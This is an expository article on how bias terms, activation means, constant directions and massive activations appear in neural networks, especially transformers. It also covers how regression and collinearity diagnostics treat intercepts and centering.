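# Bias terms and constant directions in neural network interpretability

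## Biases, means and constant directions

A neural network processes its input through a series of layers, and the numbers passed from one layer to the next are called activations. Interpretability research studies activations to work out how the network produces its output. It focuses mostly on the part that changes with the input, since that part must contain the difference between a sentence about Paris and one about Rome. But activations also contain a part that hardly changes. Some of it comes from parameters that a layer adds regardless of its input, some from quantities that vary but have a large average, and some from values that training has made nearly constant. Any method that decomposes a network has to assign this constant part to some component, and the choice affects how large the other components appear.

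### Layers, and what researchers look for in them

The basic step of a network is an affine map followed by a nonlinearity. A layer takes a vector x of incoming activations, multiplies it by a weight matrix W, adds a vector b, and applies a simple function to each entry of the result:

output = act(Wx + b)

The vector b is the *bias term*, and Wx + b is the pre-activation. Without b, the pre-activation would be zero whenever x is zero. A University of Edinburgh lecture note on linear regression removes the same restriction by adding a column of ones to the data, so the fitted function doesn't have to pass through the origin.

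The example from here on is a small neuron that computes ReLU(0.5·x1 + x2 − 4), where ReLU is a common nonlinearity that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Over some set of inputs, x1 has mean 10 and standard deviation 1, and x2 has mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The neuron outputs 5.5 + 2 − 4 = 3.5 on the input (11, 2) and 5 + 0 − 4 = 1 on the average input, (10, 0).

The −4 in this formula sets the level that 0.5·x1 + x2 must exceed for the neuron to switch on, and it lowers the output by 4 whenever the neuron is on. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) treats the switching as the effect that matters for interpretation, arguing that biases mainly change which units are active and contribute no direction of their own. This is reasonable if the aim is to find the input directions that drive a network, but it does not account for the size of the output.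 With the same switching rule but no offset, the neuron would output 7.5 on (11, 2) instead of 3.5.

Most language models today are transformers, which alternate between attention layers and MLP layers. Attention layers move information between token positions, while MLP layers transform the vector at each position separately, using affine maps like the one above. The *residual stream*, a running vector at each token position, connects the layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers, and adds that information written by one layer persists unless a later layer deletes it. Likewise, a fixed vector that an early layer adds to the stream remains part of the input to every later layer unless something cancels it.

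Researchers look for *features* in these vectors. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines a feature as a direction in activation space that corresponds to an interpretable concept. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) allow shapes other than directions, but they require the feature's activation to predict the concept's presence and to have a causal bearing on it. A common tool for finding features is the *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, a model trained to reconstruct an activation accurately from a few elements of a large learned dictionary. An SAE usually has a *decoder bias*, a vector that it adds to every reconstruction and often subtracts from its input.

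*Attribution* divides an output into contributions from inputs or internal parts. Many attribution methods aim for completeness, which *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) describes as the requirement that the contributions add up to approximately the output. *Ablation* replaces a part's activation with another value and measures what changes, typically a drop in performance (*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, 2025). According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), attribution by gradients gives a first-order approximation to the effect of an ablation. Attribution and ablation both usually need a *baseline*, a reference value that counts as the part being absent. A *circuit* is a set of network parts and connections that together carry out a particular behavior, such as continuing a repeated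 sequence.

### Four quantities that look alike

People use "the bias" loosely for at least four different things, and the example neuron has a different value for each.

Its bias term is −4. This is a parameter, stored with the model, and nobody needs any data to find it.

Its *activation mean* μ, the average vector over a stated set of inputs, is (10, 0). No parameter has to hold this value. The mean depends on the earlier layers and on which inputs are averaged.

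The x1 axis is a *constant direction*, meaning a direction in activation space along which activations have a large mean and little variation. The mean of x1 is ten standard deviations from zero. The x2 axis has a mean of zero, so it is not a constant direction.

The *effective bias*, b + Wμ, is the constant contribution that a layer receives in practice. For the neuron it is −4 + 0.5·10 + 0 = 1. Someone who looked only at the parameters would see a bias of −4 and expect the neuron to be off by default, but it is on at the average input.

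A layer without any bias parameters still has an effective bias, namely Wμ. Kutsuna (2024), in *Linearly Constrained Weights*, shows this with random numbers. The demonstration uses 100 neurons with weights between −1 and 1, 100 activation vectors with entries between 0 and 1, and all bias terms at zero. One might expect the table of pre-activations to look like noise. It has horizontal stripes instead, because each neuron has its own average level across the samples. The average for a neuron with weight vector w is

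‖w‖ · ‖μ‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between w and μ. It vanishes only if μ is zero or w is at right angles to it. With the ranges in this demonstration, the neurons' averages have a typical size of about 2.9, while a single neuron typically fluctuates by only about 1.7 from sample to sample, which is why the stripes are so visible.

Nothing in training forces b to cancel Wμ. As Kutsuna points out, training adjusts biases to reduce the loss, not to even out the averages. Having a bias parameter available does not remove the activation mean either. *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling* (2026) tests this directly on a one-layer language model with 50 million parameters. When the average state of this kind of model is decoded into a next-token prediction, it yields common function tokens such as the comma, "and" and "the". A bias could supply the same prediction, so the researchers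 added a learnable one to the decoder. The bias learned that default prediction, but the length of the mean vector fell only from 64.5 to 60.3. The suggested explanation is that the mean also does something an output bias cannot, perhaps keeping the overall size of the vector steady for the normalization step. This is only one small model, but it shows that a bias and an activation mean can coexist and even duplicate each other.

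Constant directions raise a difficulty of their own, because "little variation" means little compared with the average. Suppose a coordinate has mean 1,000 and standard deviation 50. It stays within a few percent of its average most of the time. It still varies far more, in absolute terms, than a neighbor with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a ranking of directions by variance would put it at the top. Something like this seems to happen in GPT-2 small. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, found that two directions carry 90% of the variance of its final activations. Deleting the variation along both, with the mean left in place, did no harm to the model's predictions. Earlier work had found that setting a few huge, nearly constant coordinates to zero destroys a model. Quemy takes these to be the same coordinates, on the grounds that the two directions track neither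 token position nor token frequency. If that is right, the model relies on their average level and makes almost no use of the wobble around it. (The extreme cases go by the name of *massive activations*, whose direction, *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports, stays much the same whatever the input.)

### Moving the constant

The activation mean and the bias term are linked by a short identity. Start from the pre-activation, then subtract and add Wμ:

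Wx + b = Wx − Wμ + Wμ + b = W(x − μ) + (b + Wμ)

The left side describes the layer as raw input plus bias term. The right side describes it as deviation from the mean plus effective bias. For the example neuron, the right side reads

0.5·(x1 − 10) + x2 + 1

and on (11, 2) it gives 0.5 + 2 + 1 = 3.5, as before. The two sides agree on every input, so whatever nonlinearity follows produces the same output.

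Nothing in the derivation uses the fact that μ is a mean. Any fixed vector c would do just as well, with b + Wc as the new constant. The split between "input" and "constant" is therefore a feature of the description, and one can move it anywhere without changing the function. The mean does have one special property: W(x − μ) averages to zero, which makes b + Wμ the average pre-activation. (It is not the average output. ReLU cuts off the negative values, so if x1 and x2 vary independently and follow normal distributions, the neuron's output averages about 1.4 and not 1.)

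Kindermans and colleagues used this identity to test attribution methods. They trained a network to classify handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, then built a second network for the same images with values between −1 and 0. If every input shifts by a vector m, replacing each first-layer bias b with b − w·m cancels the shift. The second network therefore had the same weights, outputs and gradients as the original. Several attribution methods nevertheless produced different heatmaps for the two networks, so their explanations depended on an arbitrary choice of pixel scale.

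The identity is exact for a single affine map, but applying it across a whole transformer takes more care because a normalization step usually stands between the residual stream and the next weight matrix. This step rescales each token's vector by a factor that depends on the vector itself, so a fixed vector in the stream reaches W with different lengths at different tokens. In *How to Dissect a Muppet*, Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022) split the output vectors of BERT, an early transformer, into four terms: the input embedding, the attention outputs, the MLP outputs, and the accumulated biases. They measured each term's share as its dot product with the whole vector, divided by the whole vector's squared length, so that the shares sum to one. The bias term made up as much as 23% of the output, but it varies by token because later normalization steps rescale the biases in it. It also includes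 the average that normalization subtracts, which is taken over the entries of one token's vector, not over inputs.

### Constant over what?

To call part of an activation constant is to say that it stays the same across some range of inputs, and the range matters. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, offer a decomposition that makes this concrete. They write the activation at position t of text c as

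h = μ + pos(t) + ctx(c) + residual

Here μ is the global mean, pos(t) is the average deviation from μ at position t, and ctx(c) is the average deviation within text c.

Only μ is the same on all inputs. The positional part is constant in a weaker sense, because it has one value at the tenth token of every text and another at the eleventh. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) uses a similar split, with a mean vector and an offset for each position. The distinction matters much more in some models than in others. By Song and Zhong's measure, which compares largest singular values and averages over layers, the positional part is 0.84 times the size of the centered activations in GPT-2 on a corpus of web text. In Llama 2, on the same corpus, the ratio is 0.14. Subtracting one global mean from GPT-2's activations therefore leaves a large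 component that does not depend on what the text says. Token types can have a similar effect, since a comma may contribute much the same vector wherever it occurs. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) found that, late in the context, the current token and the task's identity together explain most of the variance in the hidden states it examined.

The weakest kind of constancy holds only within one dataset. Applying Song and Zhong's formula to a single text makes ctx(c) zero and moves everything characteristic of that text into μ, so the subject matter looks like a property of the network. Narrow test sets routinely create the same confusion. In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) studied a small transformer that adds numbers modulo 113. Every input has the form x, y, "=", and the network gives its answer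 at the third position. The embedding of "=" is therefore the same on every example and can't be distinguished from a bias term using that dataset alone.

The example neuron has the same problem. Its effective bias is 1 when x1 averages 10. On a dataset where x1 averaged 2, the same weights would give an effective bias of −4 + 0.5·2 = −3, and the neuron would be off at the mean. An activation mean therefore needs to be reported with its dataset.

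### Three treatments and an open question

Interpretability methods deal with the constant part in one of three ways:

- *Mean-centering* subtracts the activation mean and analyzes the deviations that remain.
- A *homogeneous coordinate* is an extra activation entry that always equals one, which lets the weight matrix absorb b as an additional column; Elhage and colleagues leave biases out of their equations on the strength of this.
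- A *constant feature* is a dictionary element or graph node that is active on every input and stands for the constant part.

The constant feature does not fit Barez and colleagues' definition well, because a feature that is always active cannot help predict whether a concept is present. It may still have a large causal effect.

All three can represent the neuron exactly, but they don't determine how to divide up its output. On the input (11, 2), the neuron outputs 3.5. The x1 term is 5.5 in the original formula, which is more than the entire output, but only 0.5 in the centered formula.

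## Where constant directions come from in trained networks

The example neuron has an input, x1, that averages 10. In a trained network, such an average sometimes comes from a parameter that anyone can look up, but the largest constants in current language models don't come from bias parameters.

### Learned offsets

In GPT-2, every attention layer and every MLP layer adds a bias term to its output before the output enters the residual stream. GPT-2 small has twelve layers of each kind, so its final residual stream contains the sum of 24 learned bias vectors, and this sum is the same at every token of every text.

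Many recent models have no bias vectors. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes the design of Meta's Llama models, which strongly influenced later open models such as Qwen and Mistral. Llama's attention and MLP layers multiply by weight matrices without adding a bias. This saves few parameters, since a square matrix of width 4,096 has about 16.8 million entries and its bias only 4,096. Developers leave the bias out mainly because large models have trained well without it, and adding it would take a little time in every layer for no clear benefit. Some models without biases in their large projections keep learned offsets elsewhere.

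Normalization can add a constant as well. GPT-2 and BERT use LayerNorm, which computes

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − m)/s + b_LN

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of one token's vector, γ is a learned scale for each entry, ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and b_LN is a learned offset. The offset is added after the division by s, so unlike a fixed vector in the stream, it reaches the next weight matrix W at full size at every token. This adds W·b_LN to the next layer's own bias term. Llama-style models lack this constant too, because they use RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square of the entries and has a scale but no offset.

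### An offset that encodes word frequency

The last LayerNorm in GPT-2 shows that such an offset can carry information. The model scores each word in its vocabulary by taking the dot product of its final vector with the word's embedding w. If h is the normalized vector before the offset, the score is

w·h + w·b_LN

The second term is a fixed bonus or penalty for each word, whatever the text. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) found in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* that this term follows word frequency closely in GPT-2 small, with a rank correlation of 0.78. When they removed the offset, the model gave rare words too much probability and common words too little. The KL divergence between its average prediction and the word frequencies of its training corpus, which is zero when the two distributions match, rose from 0.14 to 0.83.

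The effect depends on the model. In GPT-2 xl, the largest version, removing the offset raised the divergence only from 0.14 to 0.17. The larger model evidently gets word frequency from somewhere else, which Kobayashi and colleagues do not identify. The source may be the average of h, since the average state of the one-layer language model described earlier decoded into commas and function words. BERT also shows that the architecture is an unreliable guide to where a constant is stored. Removing b_LN from BERT base raised the divergence from 0.20 to 0.39, while removing the separate output bias, which has one entry per word and could easily store frequencies, raised it only to 0.23.

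The offset is the same on every input, but it reflects word frequencies in the training data, and further training on different text changes it. After the researchers trained GPT-2 small on abstracts of machine learning papers, the correlation between w·b_LN and word frequency in those abstracts rose from 0.38 to 0.62, while the correlation with word frequency in the original corpus fell from 0.78 to 0.73.

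### Averages that no parameter stores

Nonlinearities give a network's activations a nonzero average even when the network has no bias terms or offsets. ReLU does this by setting negative values to zero. Llama-style MLP layers pass one projection of the input through SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, and multiply the result by a second projection. This product can have a nonzero average even if both factors average zero, provided they are correlated. The layer's output matrix then turns these averages into a fixed vector in the residual stream.

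Attention layers preserve an average that is already there. An attention head gives each token a weighted sum of vectors from the tokens it can see, with weights p that are positive and add up to one. Write each incoming vector as μ + d, the mean plus a deviation. With V for the head's value matrix, the weighted sum is

Σ p·V(μ + d) = Vμ + Σ p·Vd

An attention head passes the constant Vμ through at full strength whatever the attention pattern is, while the deviations of different tokens partly cancel. The head can therefore increase the constant's share of a vector without a bias term.

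Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*, tracked this process in Qwen3-0.6B, a small bias-free model. They divided the length of the mean vector by the root-mean-square length of the individual token vectors. This ratio is 0 if the mean is zero and 1 if every token has the same vector. For the example neuron's inputs, it is about 0.98. In Qwen3-0.6B, the ratio generally grew over training, most clearly in the early and middle layers. Attention and MLP layers both increased it early in training, and later the increase came mainly from the MLP layers.

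The mean also came to account for many of the most extreme activation values. Among the largest 0.1% in deep layers, its median share of the squared value rose from almost nothing to about 95% by the end of training. Cao and colleagues care about this because extreme values make activations hard to store with few bits, but it matters just as much for interpreting activations. In this model, a large value in a deep layer usually reflects the average and carries little information about the text. The operator measurements come from a single small model, so they don't show how strong the effect is in larger ones.

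### Averages tied to a position

GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token embeddings, so the tenth token of every text receives the same vector. Llama 2 rotates the queries and keys inside attention according to position, so no position vector enters its residual stream directly. This difference probably explains much of the gap Song and Zhong measured between the two models. BERT, which also adds position vectors to its input, came close to GPT-2, with a ratio of 0.78 on the same corpus.

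In GPT-2, the position averages lie close to a subspace of about 11 dimensions, out of 768 in the smallest version, and trace a smooth curve through it as the position increases. They are also nearly orthogonal to the averages of individual texts, with a typical cosine of about 0.05. GPT-2 shows much the same structure on computer code, and another model, BLOOM, shows it even on random tokens, so the pattern is not a by-product of ordinary prose.

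### Massive activations

The most extreme constant activations occur at only a few tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes them and proposes that they act as biases. It loosely defines an activation as massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least around 1,000 times the median of its hidden state. In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations occur in two of the 4,096 dimensions (1415 and 2533) and at two tokens, the first token of the text and the first period or newline. A short sentence has about 40,000 activations at a given layer, and at most four of them are massive. In one example, these four had magnitudes of 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, against a median of 0.2. Massive activations appear abruptly at layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30.

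Across 100 texts, the largest value averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141. To test whether the average or the variation matters, the researchers replaced each massive activation with either zero or its mean, only at the layer where it first appears, and let the rest of the computation run as usual. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Accuracy is the average over five question-answering and reasoning tests.

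| Model | Measure | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | Perplexity, WikiText | 5.47 | infinite | 5.47 |
| LLaMA2-7B | Accuracy | 68.95% | 36.75% | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Perplexity, WikiText | 4.88 | 5,729 | 4.88 |
| LLaMA2-13B | Accuracy | 71.94% | 37.50% | 71.92% |

When the massive activations are set to zero, the two models do no better than guessing on the tests. Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations has no effect, so overwriting activations does not in itself cause the damage. Setting the massive activations to their means causes no notable change. This is good evidence that these two models need the average level of the massive activations but not their variation, as one would expect of a bias.

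These large values differ from an ordinary bias because they are absent at most tokens. If a value of 2,557 occurs once in a text of 4,096 tokens, it adds only 0.6 to the average of its dimension. Subtracting a global mean therefore leaves the value almost unchanged at the token that has it and introduces a small error at every other token.

### How a constant at one token reaches the others

Other tokens receive the constant through attention. In LLaMA2-7B, from layer 3 onward, most attention goes to the two tokens with massive activations, the first word and a period, even though these seldom matter much to what comes next. Such tokens are called *attention sinks*. Sun, Chen and colleagues split the output of an attention layer into the part from the sinks and the part from all other tokens. The part from the sinks was nearly identical at every receiving token and similar across texts,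 so it in effect acted as a bias added to the layer's output.

Normalization helps make this part so uniform. If the values 2,622 and 1,547 belong to one token of LLaMA2-7B, the root mean square of its 4,096 entries is about 47.6. Ignoring signs and the learned scale, dividing by this number turns the two large entries into 55.1 and 32.5, and a typical entry of 0.2 into 0.004. If 802 and 477 belong to the other token, its two large entries become 55.0 and 32.7. The large values of the two tokens originally differed by a factor of about three, but the next layer receives almost the same vector from both. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that, in general, the ratio between the massive dimensions is nearly fixed, so normalization erases most of what distinguishes one such token from another.

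If massive activations stand in for a missing bias, supplying the bias should make them unnecessary. Sun, Chen and colleagues tested this by giving each attention head an extra learned key and value, so that every token could attend to a fixed vector that doesn't belong to any word. They trained a GPT-2 with this change, a standard GPT-2, and a GPT-2 with an extra sink token at the start of each text. All three performed equally well, but only the model with explicit key and value biases had no massive activations.

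Image models gave similar results. Some vision transformers have *register tokens*, extra learned tokens intended to store information about the whole image. Replacing all register activations with their averages left the largest model's accuracy at 87.0%, so classification does not need these activations to vary with the image.

### What a wider set of models showed

The original tests on language models covered few architectures. Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated them on a much wider range in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*. Setting massive activations to their means left perplexity essentially unchanged across the models that had them, which supports the claim that these activations are constant.

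Massive activations are indispensable only in some models. Setting them to zero raised perplexity on WikiText from 9.07 to 6,249 in LLaMA-3.2-1B and from 4.99 to about 26 million in Mistral-7B. The increase was smaller in Falcon-7B (10.89 to 109.65) and slight in Gemma-2-9B (6.38 to 7.09) and Phi-4 (6.08 to 6.23). Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator of which models would break. Only an intervention can show whether a model depends on a large, steady activation or can nearly do without it.

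They found massive activations at ordinary words as well, such as "polished" and "cold", in Falcon-7B and some Gemma-3 models. Gemma-7B and the Gemma-2 models had massive activations only when the input began with the special marker for the start of a text. Explicit key and value biases again shrank the activations in GPT-2, but scores on a reasoning test were lower. The biases did not shrink the largest activation in a one-billion-parameter Llama model, where it was 1,512 with them and 1,416 without. The GPT-2 experiment therefore does not support the general conclusion that networks with explicit attention biases stop learning their own.

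A 2026 result suggests that attention sinks do more than add a bias. A sink adds p·v to a head's output, where v is the sink's value vector, which is nearly the same for any text, and p is the share of attention the sink receives, which can depend on the text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained versions of a seven-billion-parameter model with gates that scale the output of attention. Gates computed from the current activation cut their measure of how common sinks are from 46.0% to 4.5%, and the largest activation from 3,818 to 202, without worsening perplexity. Gates with a fixed learned setting left the sink measure at 42.2%. They conclude that sinks let a model reduce a head's output when its information is not useful. A head that sends nearly all its attention to a sink adds a constant, as a bias term would, but it also stops copying from other tokens, which a bias term would not make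 it do.

### How a network without biases builds a constant

Several studies from 2026 trace massive activations to an MLP layer near the start of the network. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that one or two early layers write the large values into the stream, that the middle layers leave them alone, and that a few late layers cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. For Llama 2 7B they describe the early layer as a quadratic amplifier. Each affected output dimension is approximately

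λ·(s·x)²

where x is the normalized input, s is a trigger direction that the affected dimensions share, and λ is large. An input that lines up with s produces a huge output, while most tokens hardly line up with it.

The first token aligns with s because it can attend only to itself. Its attention weights are therefore the same in every text, so attention reduces to one fixed linear map, which steers the token toward s. The token's meaning matters little. In the seven models tested, over 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* provides a further check with Qwen3-4B, which has no start-of-text marker. That model's first token varies from text to text, so the constant can't simply be the embedding of one special token.

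Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, dispute the quadratic account's assumption that SiLU passes its input through almost unchanged at these tokens. This was approximately true in only one of the six models they examined. They point instead to a single input dimension, which is number 894 in LLaMA-3.2-1B. In one example, that dimension had a value of 8.8 at the first token, while every other dimension stayed below 2. When this input is large, one column of the MLP layer's output matrix dominates the result, and that column already has the shape of the massive activation.

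Without bias terms, the network can still add a constant vector. It stores the vector as a column of weights and multiplies it by a number that is nearly the same in every text, which amounts to adding a bias at that token.

Mao and colleagues also overwrote dimension 894 at the first token. Once they pushed it far enough below zero, the massive activations vanished and the share of attention going to the first token in the next layer fell from 0.89 to about 0.46, which is still a lot for one token. This fits the finding of Sun, Canziani and colleagues that sinks can exist without massive activations. In a model with a different normalization scheme, the largest activation was only 92, but there were nearly as many sinks as in the standard model.

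Researchers understand how the network computes these values better than why training produces them. Mao and colleagues do not explain why a particular dimension becomes the trigger. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) proposes that massive activations push a network's internal vectors away from the points where its nonlinearities switch, so small changes to the input alter the output less. The paper reports that the rise of massive activations during language model training correlates closely with resistance to adversarial changes in the token embeddings. This correlation is a reason to test the idea by intervention.

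### A constant left by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, meaning further training on a smaller dataset, can add a constant whose content a person can read. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models that they or other researchers had fine-tuned on narrow material, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 samples of unrelated text and took the difference between the two models' mean activations at each of the first five token positions in a middle layer.

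This difference clearly reflected the model's special topic, so fine-tuning had changed more than how the model handles that topic. When the researchers decoded the vectors into tokens, between 20% and 80% of the top tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning data, depending on the model and the type of training. Adding a scaled-up copy of the vector during generation also brought the topic into unrelated answers. For example, when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model trained to love cats began to write about cat coffee.

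The researchers then gave this information to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each model had learned. It identified the broad objective 91% of the time. An agent that could only chat with the models did so 39% of the time, even with ten times as many questions.

The proposed cause of the shift is overfitting. Every training example shares a topic, so the model can reduce its error by representing that topic all the time. To test this, Minder and colleagues replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along the shift with the original model's value. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse. Predictions on ordinary text improved in two of the three models, but the result for the third, Gemma 3 1B, was hard to interpret because its activations had changed so much overall. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the shift, though sometimes the model then learned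 the intended facts less well. Broad chat training left little or no trace of this kind, so the finding applies to narrow fine-tuning, not to fine-tuning in general.

### Sorting the sources by how constant they are

The three degrees of constancy from the previous section separate these cases, though not always neatly.

| What it stays constant across | Sources |
|---|---|
| All inputs | Bias terms; LayerNorm offsets, including the one that encodes word frequency; average layer outputs over broad text; the fine-tuning shift |
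| All texts, at a given position or type of token | Position averages; massive activations |
| One dataset only | The part of any average that comes from the dataset's shared subject matter |

Bias terms and offsets belong exactly in the top row because they are parameters. Average layer outputs belong there only to the extent that the averaging set is broad. The fine-tuning shift is also an average, and it tends to carry less information at later positions. Massive activations in the residual stream belong in the middle row, since most tokens don't have them. In the attention output, they come close to the top row because the sinks send nearly the same vector to almost every later token.

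The fine-tuning shift began in the bottom row. Its topic was constant only within the fine-tuning data, and training made the model represent that topic on unrelated text as well.

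## What regression and factor analysis say about intercepts

Linear regression fits an affine map, the same kind of function that a network layer applies before its nonlinearity. Statisticians call the bias term of this map the *intercept*, and they have argued for decades about whether to subtract averages before an analysis. They mostly agree on the algebra but disagree about which quantity a researcher needs to know, and the answer depends on what zero means for each variable.

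### Two routes to the same slopes

Suppose a regression predicts y as w·x + b, where w holds the slopes and b is the intercept. Least squares chooses the w and b that minimize Σ(y − w·x − b)². If the data include a column of ones, b is simply the slope on that column. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives

b = ȳ − w·x̄

where the bars mark averages over the data. Substituting this into the sum gives

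Σ((y − ȳ) − w·(x − x̄))²

This is the least-squares problem for centered data without an intercept, so fitting an intercept gives the same slopes as centering the data first and fitting without one. The formula for b then gives the intercept.

The example neuron illustrates this on the four inputs (9, 2), (9, −2), (11, 2) and (11, −2), which have the means and standard deviations assumed earlier. Its pre-activations are 2.5, −1.5, 3.5 and −0.5, with an average of 1. Suppose a researcher sees only x1 and these pre-activations. The products of their deviations from the mean sum to 2 and the squared deviations of x1 sum to 4, so the slope is 0.5 and the intercept is 1 − 0.5·10 = −4. The regression recovers the neuron's true weight on x1 and its bias term even though x2 is missing, because x2 averages zero and is uncorrelated with x1 in these inputs.

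### Forcing the line through the origin

Someone who neither centers the data nor adds a column of ones forces the line to pass through zero. Its slope is then Σxy/Σx². On the same four inputs this is 42/404, or about 0.104, roughly a fifth of the true value. Splitting each sum into a part from the deviations and a part from the averages shows why:

slope = (Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) + n·x̄·ȳ) / (Σ(x − x̄)² + n·x̄²) = (2 + 40)/(4 + 400)

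The fitted slope is a weighted average of the centered slope, 0.5, with a weight of 1%, and the ratio of the averages, ȳ/x̄ = 0.1, with a weight of 99%. It therefore contains almost no information about how y changes with x. If the centered slope were −0.5 and the averages stayed the same, the line through the origin would still have a positive slope, 0.094.

R², the usual measure of fit, can hide this failure. It is the share of the variation in y that a regression accounts for. With an intercept, R² compares the squared errors with Σ(y − ȳ)². Without one, software commonly compares them with Σy². Salmerón Gómez, García García and García Pérez (2019) give both definitions in *Centered and non-centered variance inflation factor* and note that they agree only if y averages zero.

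| Line | Slope | Squared error | R² relative to ȳ | R² relative to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With intercept | 0.5 | 16.0 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Through the origin | 0.104 | 16.6 | 0.02 | 0.21 |

The line with an intercept fits better under either definition, but software that switches definitions would report 0.06 for that line and 0.21 for the line without an intercept.

A regression line through the origin is reasonable when theory fixes y at zero for x = 0 and the relation is linear from there through the range of the data. You can't check either condition with data where x only runs from 9 to 11.

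### Why ridge regression leaves the intercept alone

Ridge regression adds a penalty, λ‖w‖², to the squared error. This shrinks the slopes toward zero, which makes them less accurate on average but less sensitive to noise. The standard version leaves b out of the penalty, so the formula b = ȳ − w·x̄ still holds. With λ = 4, the slope in the example falls from 0.5 to 2/(4 + 4) = 0.25 and the intercept moves to −1.5, but the prediction at the average input is still 1. As λ grows, the slope approaches zero and every prediction approaches the average output, which is reasonable when the predictors are unreliable.

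Also penalizing b makes the results depend on an arbitrary zero point. With centered x1 and λ = 4, the slope is again 0.25, but the intercept becomes 4/(4 + 4) = 0.5, so the prediction at the average input is only half the average output. Adding 100 to every y would raise the predictions by only 50. With raw x1, the slope is 0.106, so the same data give a different line. Converting temperatures from kelvins to degrees Celsius would change the predictions in the same way.

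This mistake is easy to make with a column of ones, since a program that penalizes the weight on every column will penalize the intercept too. (The size of the constant in that column then matters as well, which becomes relevant for homogeneous coordinates.)

### The dispute over centering and collinearity

Researchers often use ridge regression because of *collinearity*, a near-linear relation among the predictors. When two predictors rise and fall together, the data contain little information about their separate slopes. Similarly, a predictor that hardly varies is nearly collinear with the intercept's column of ones.

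*Diagnosis and quantification of the non-essential collinearity*, by Salmerón Gómez, Rodríguez Sánchez and García García, gives an example with four data points. The values of x are 3.1, 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1, and y equals 1 + 0.5x plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Least squares estimates an intercept of 9.97 and a slope of −2.51. Changing the third x from 3.0 to 3.12 changes these estimates to −11.47 and 4.53. Both lines have a height of about 2.37 at the average x, but their slopes differ greatly. Because the data lie far from x = 0, even a small change in slope moves the intercept a long way.

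Donald Marquardt and Ronald Snee called collinearity between a predictor and the intercept *non-essential*, and collinearity among the predictors themselves *essential*. Centering removes the non-essential kind, and in 1980 Marquardt urged researchers to standardize their predictors, which includes centering them. David Belsley objected in a 1984 article, "Demeaning Conditioning Diagnostics through Centering". He accepted that centering has some uses but rejected its use in testing for collinearity.

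The test in question is the *condition number*. To compute it, one scales every column of the data to unit length, including the column of ones, and divides the largest singular value of the resulting matrix by the smallest. A value above 30 usually counts as serious. For a single predictor with a positive mean, the formula is

√((1 + a)/(1 − a)), where a = x̄/√(variance + x̄²)

For the neuron's x1, a is 0.995 and the condition number is 20.05. For a single coordinate, a is the same ratio of mean to root mean square that Cao and colleagues tracked in Qwen3-0.6B. Centering x1 reduces a to 0 and the condition number to 1, its minimum. Salmerón Gómez and colleagues show that the condition number exceeds the usual cutoffs of 20 and 30 when the standard deviation is below about 10% and 6.7% of the mean, respectively. In statistical terms, a constant direction is therefore a predictor collinear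 with the intercept.

Belsley's main example was a data set of 20 rows in which both predictors stay within half a percent of 1. *Collinearity diagnostics* (2020), an article from the statistical software company SAS, reports that the data set's condition number is 1,242 before centering and 1 after. Centering has a similar effect on the *variance inflation factor*, another popular test, which equals 1/(1 − R²), with R² taken from a regression of one predictor on the others. For Belsley's data, Salmerón Gómez and colleagues obtained a factor of 100,032 with the uncentered R² and 1 with the usual centered R². SAS also found the effect in ordinary fitness data, where three condition indices (the condition number's ratio, computed for each singular value in turn) were above 30 before centering and none was large afterwards.

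Belsley argued that the centered figure gives "information about the wrong problem." A condition number measures how sensitive the estimates are to small relative changes in the data, and the size of a relative change depends on the zero point. In the example with four points, moving x from 3.0 to 3.12 is a change of 4%. After centering, the same x is −0.025, and the same move is almost five times the magnitude of x. The uncentered figure is more relevant if measurement errors are a few percent of each reading, and the centered figure is more relevant if they are a few percent of the spread between readings.

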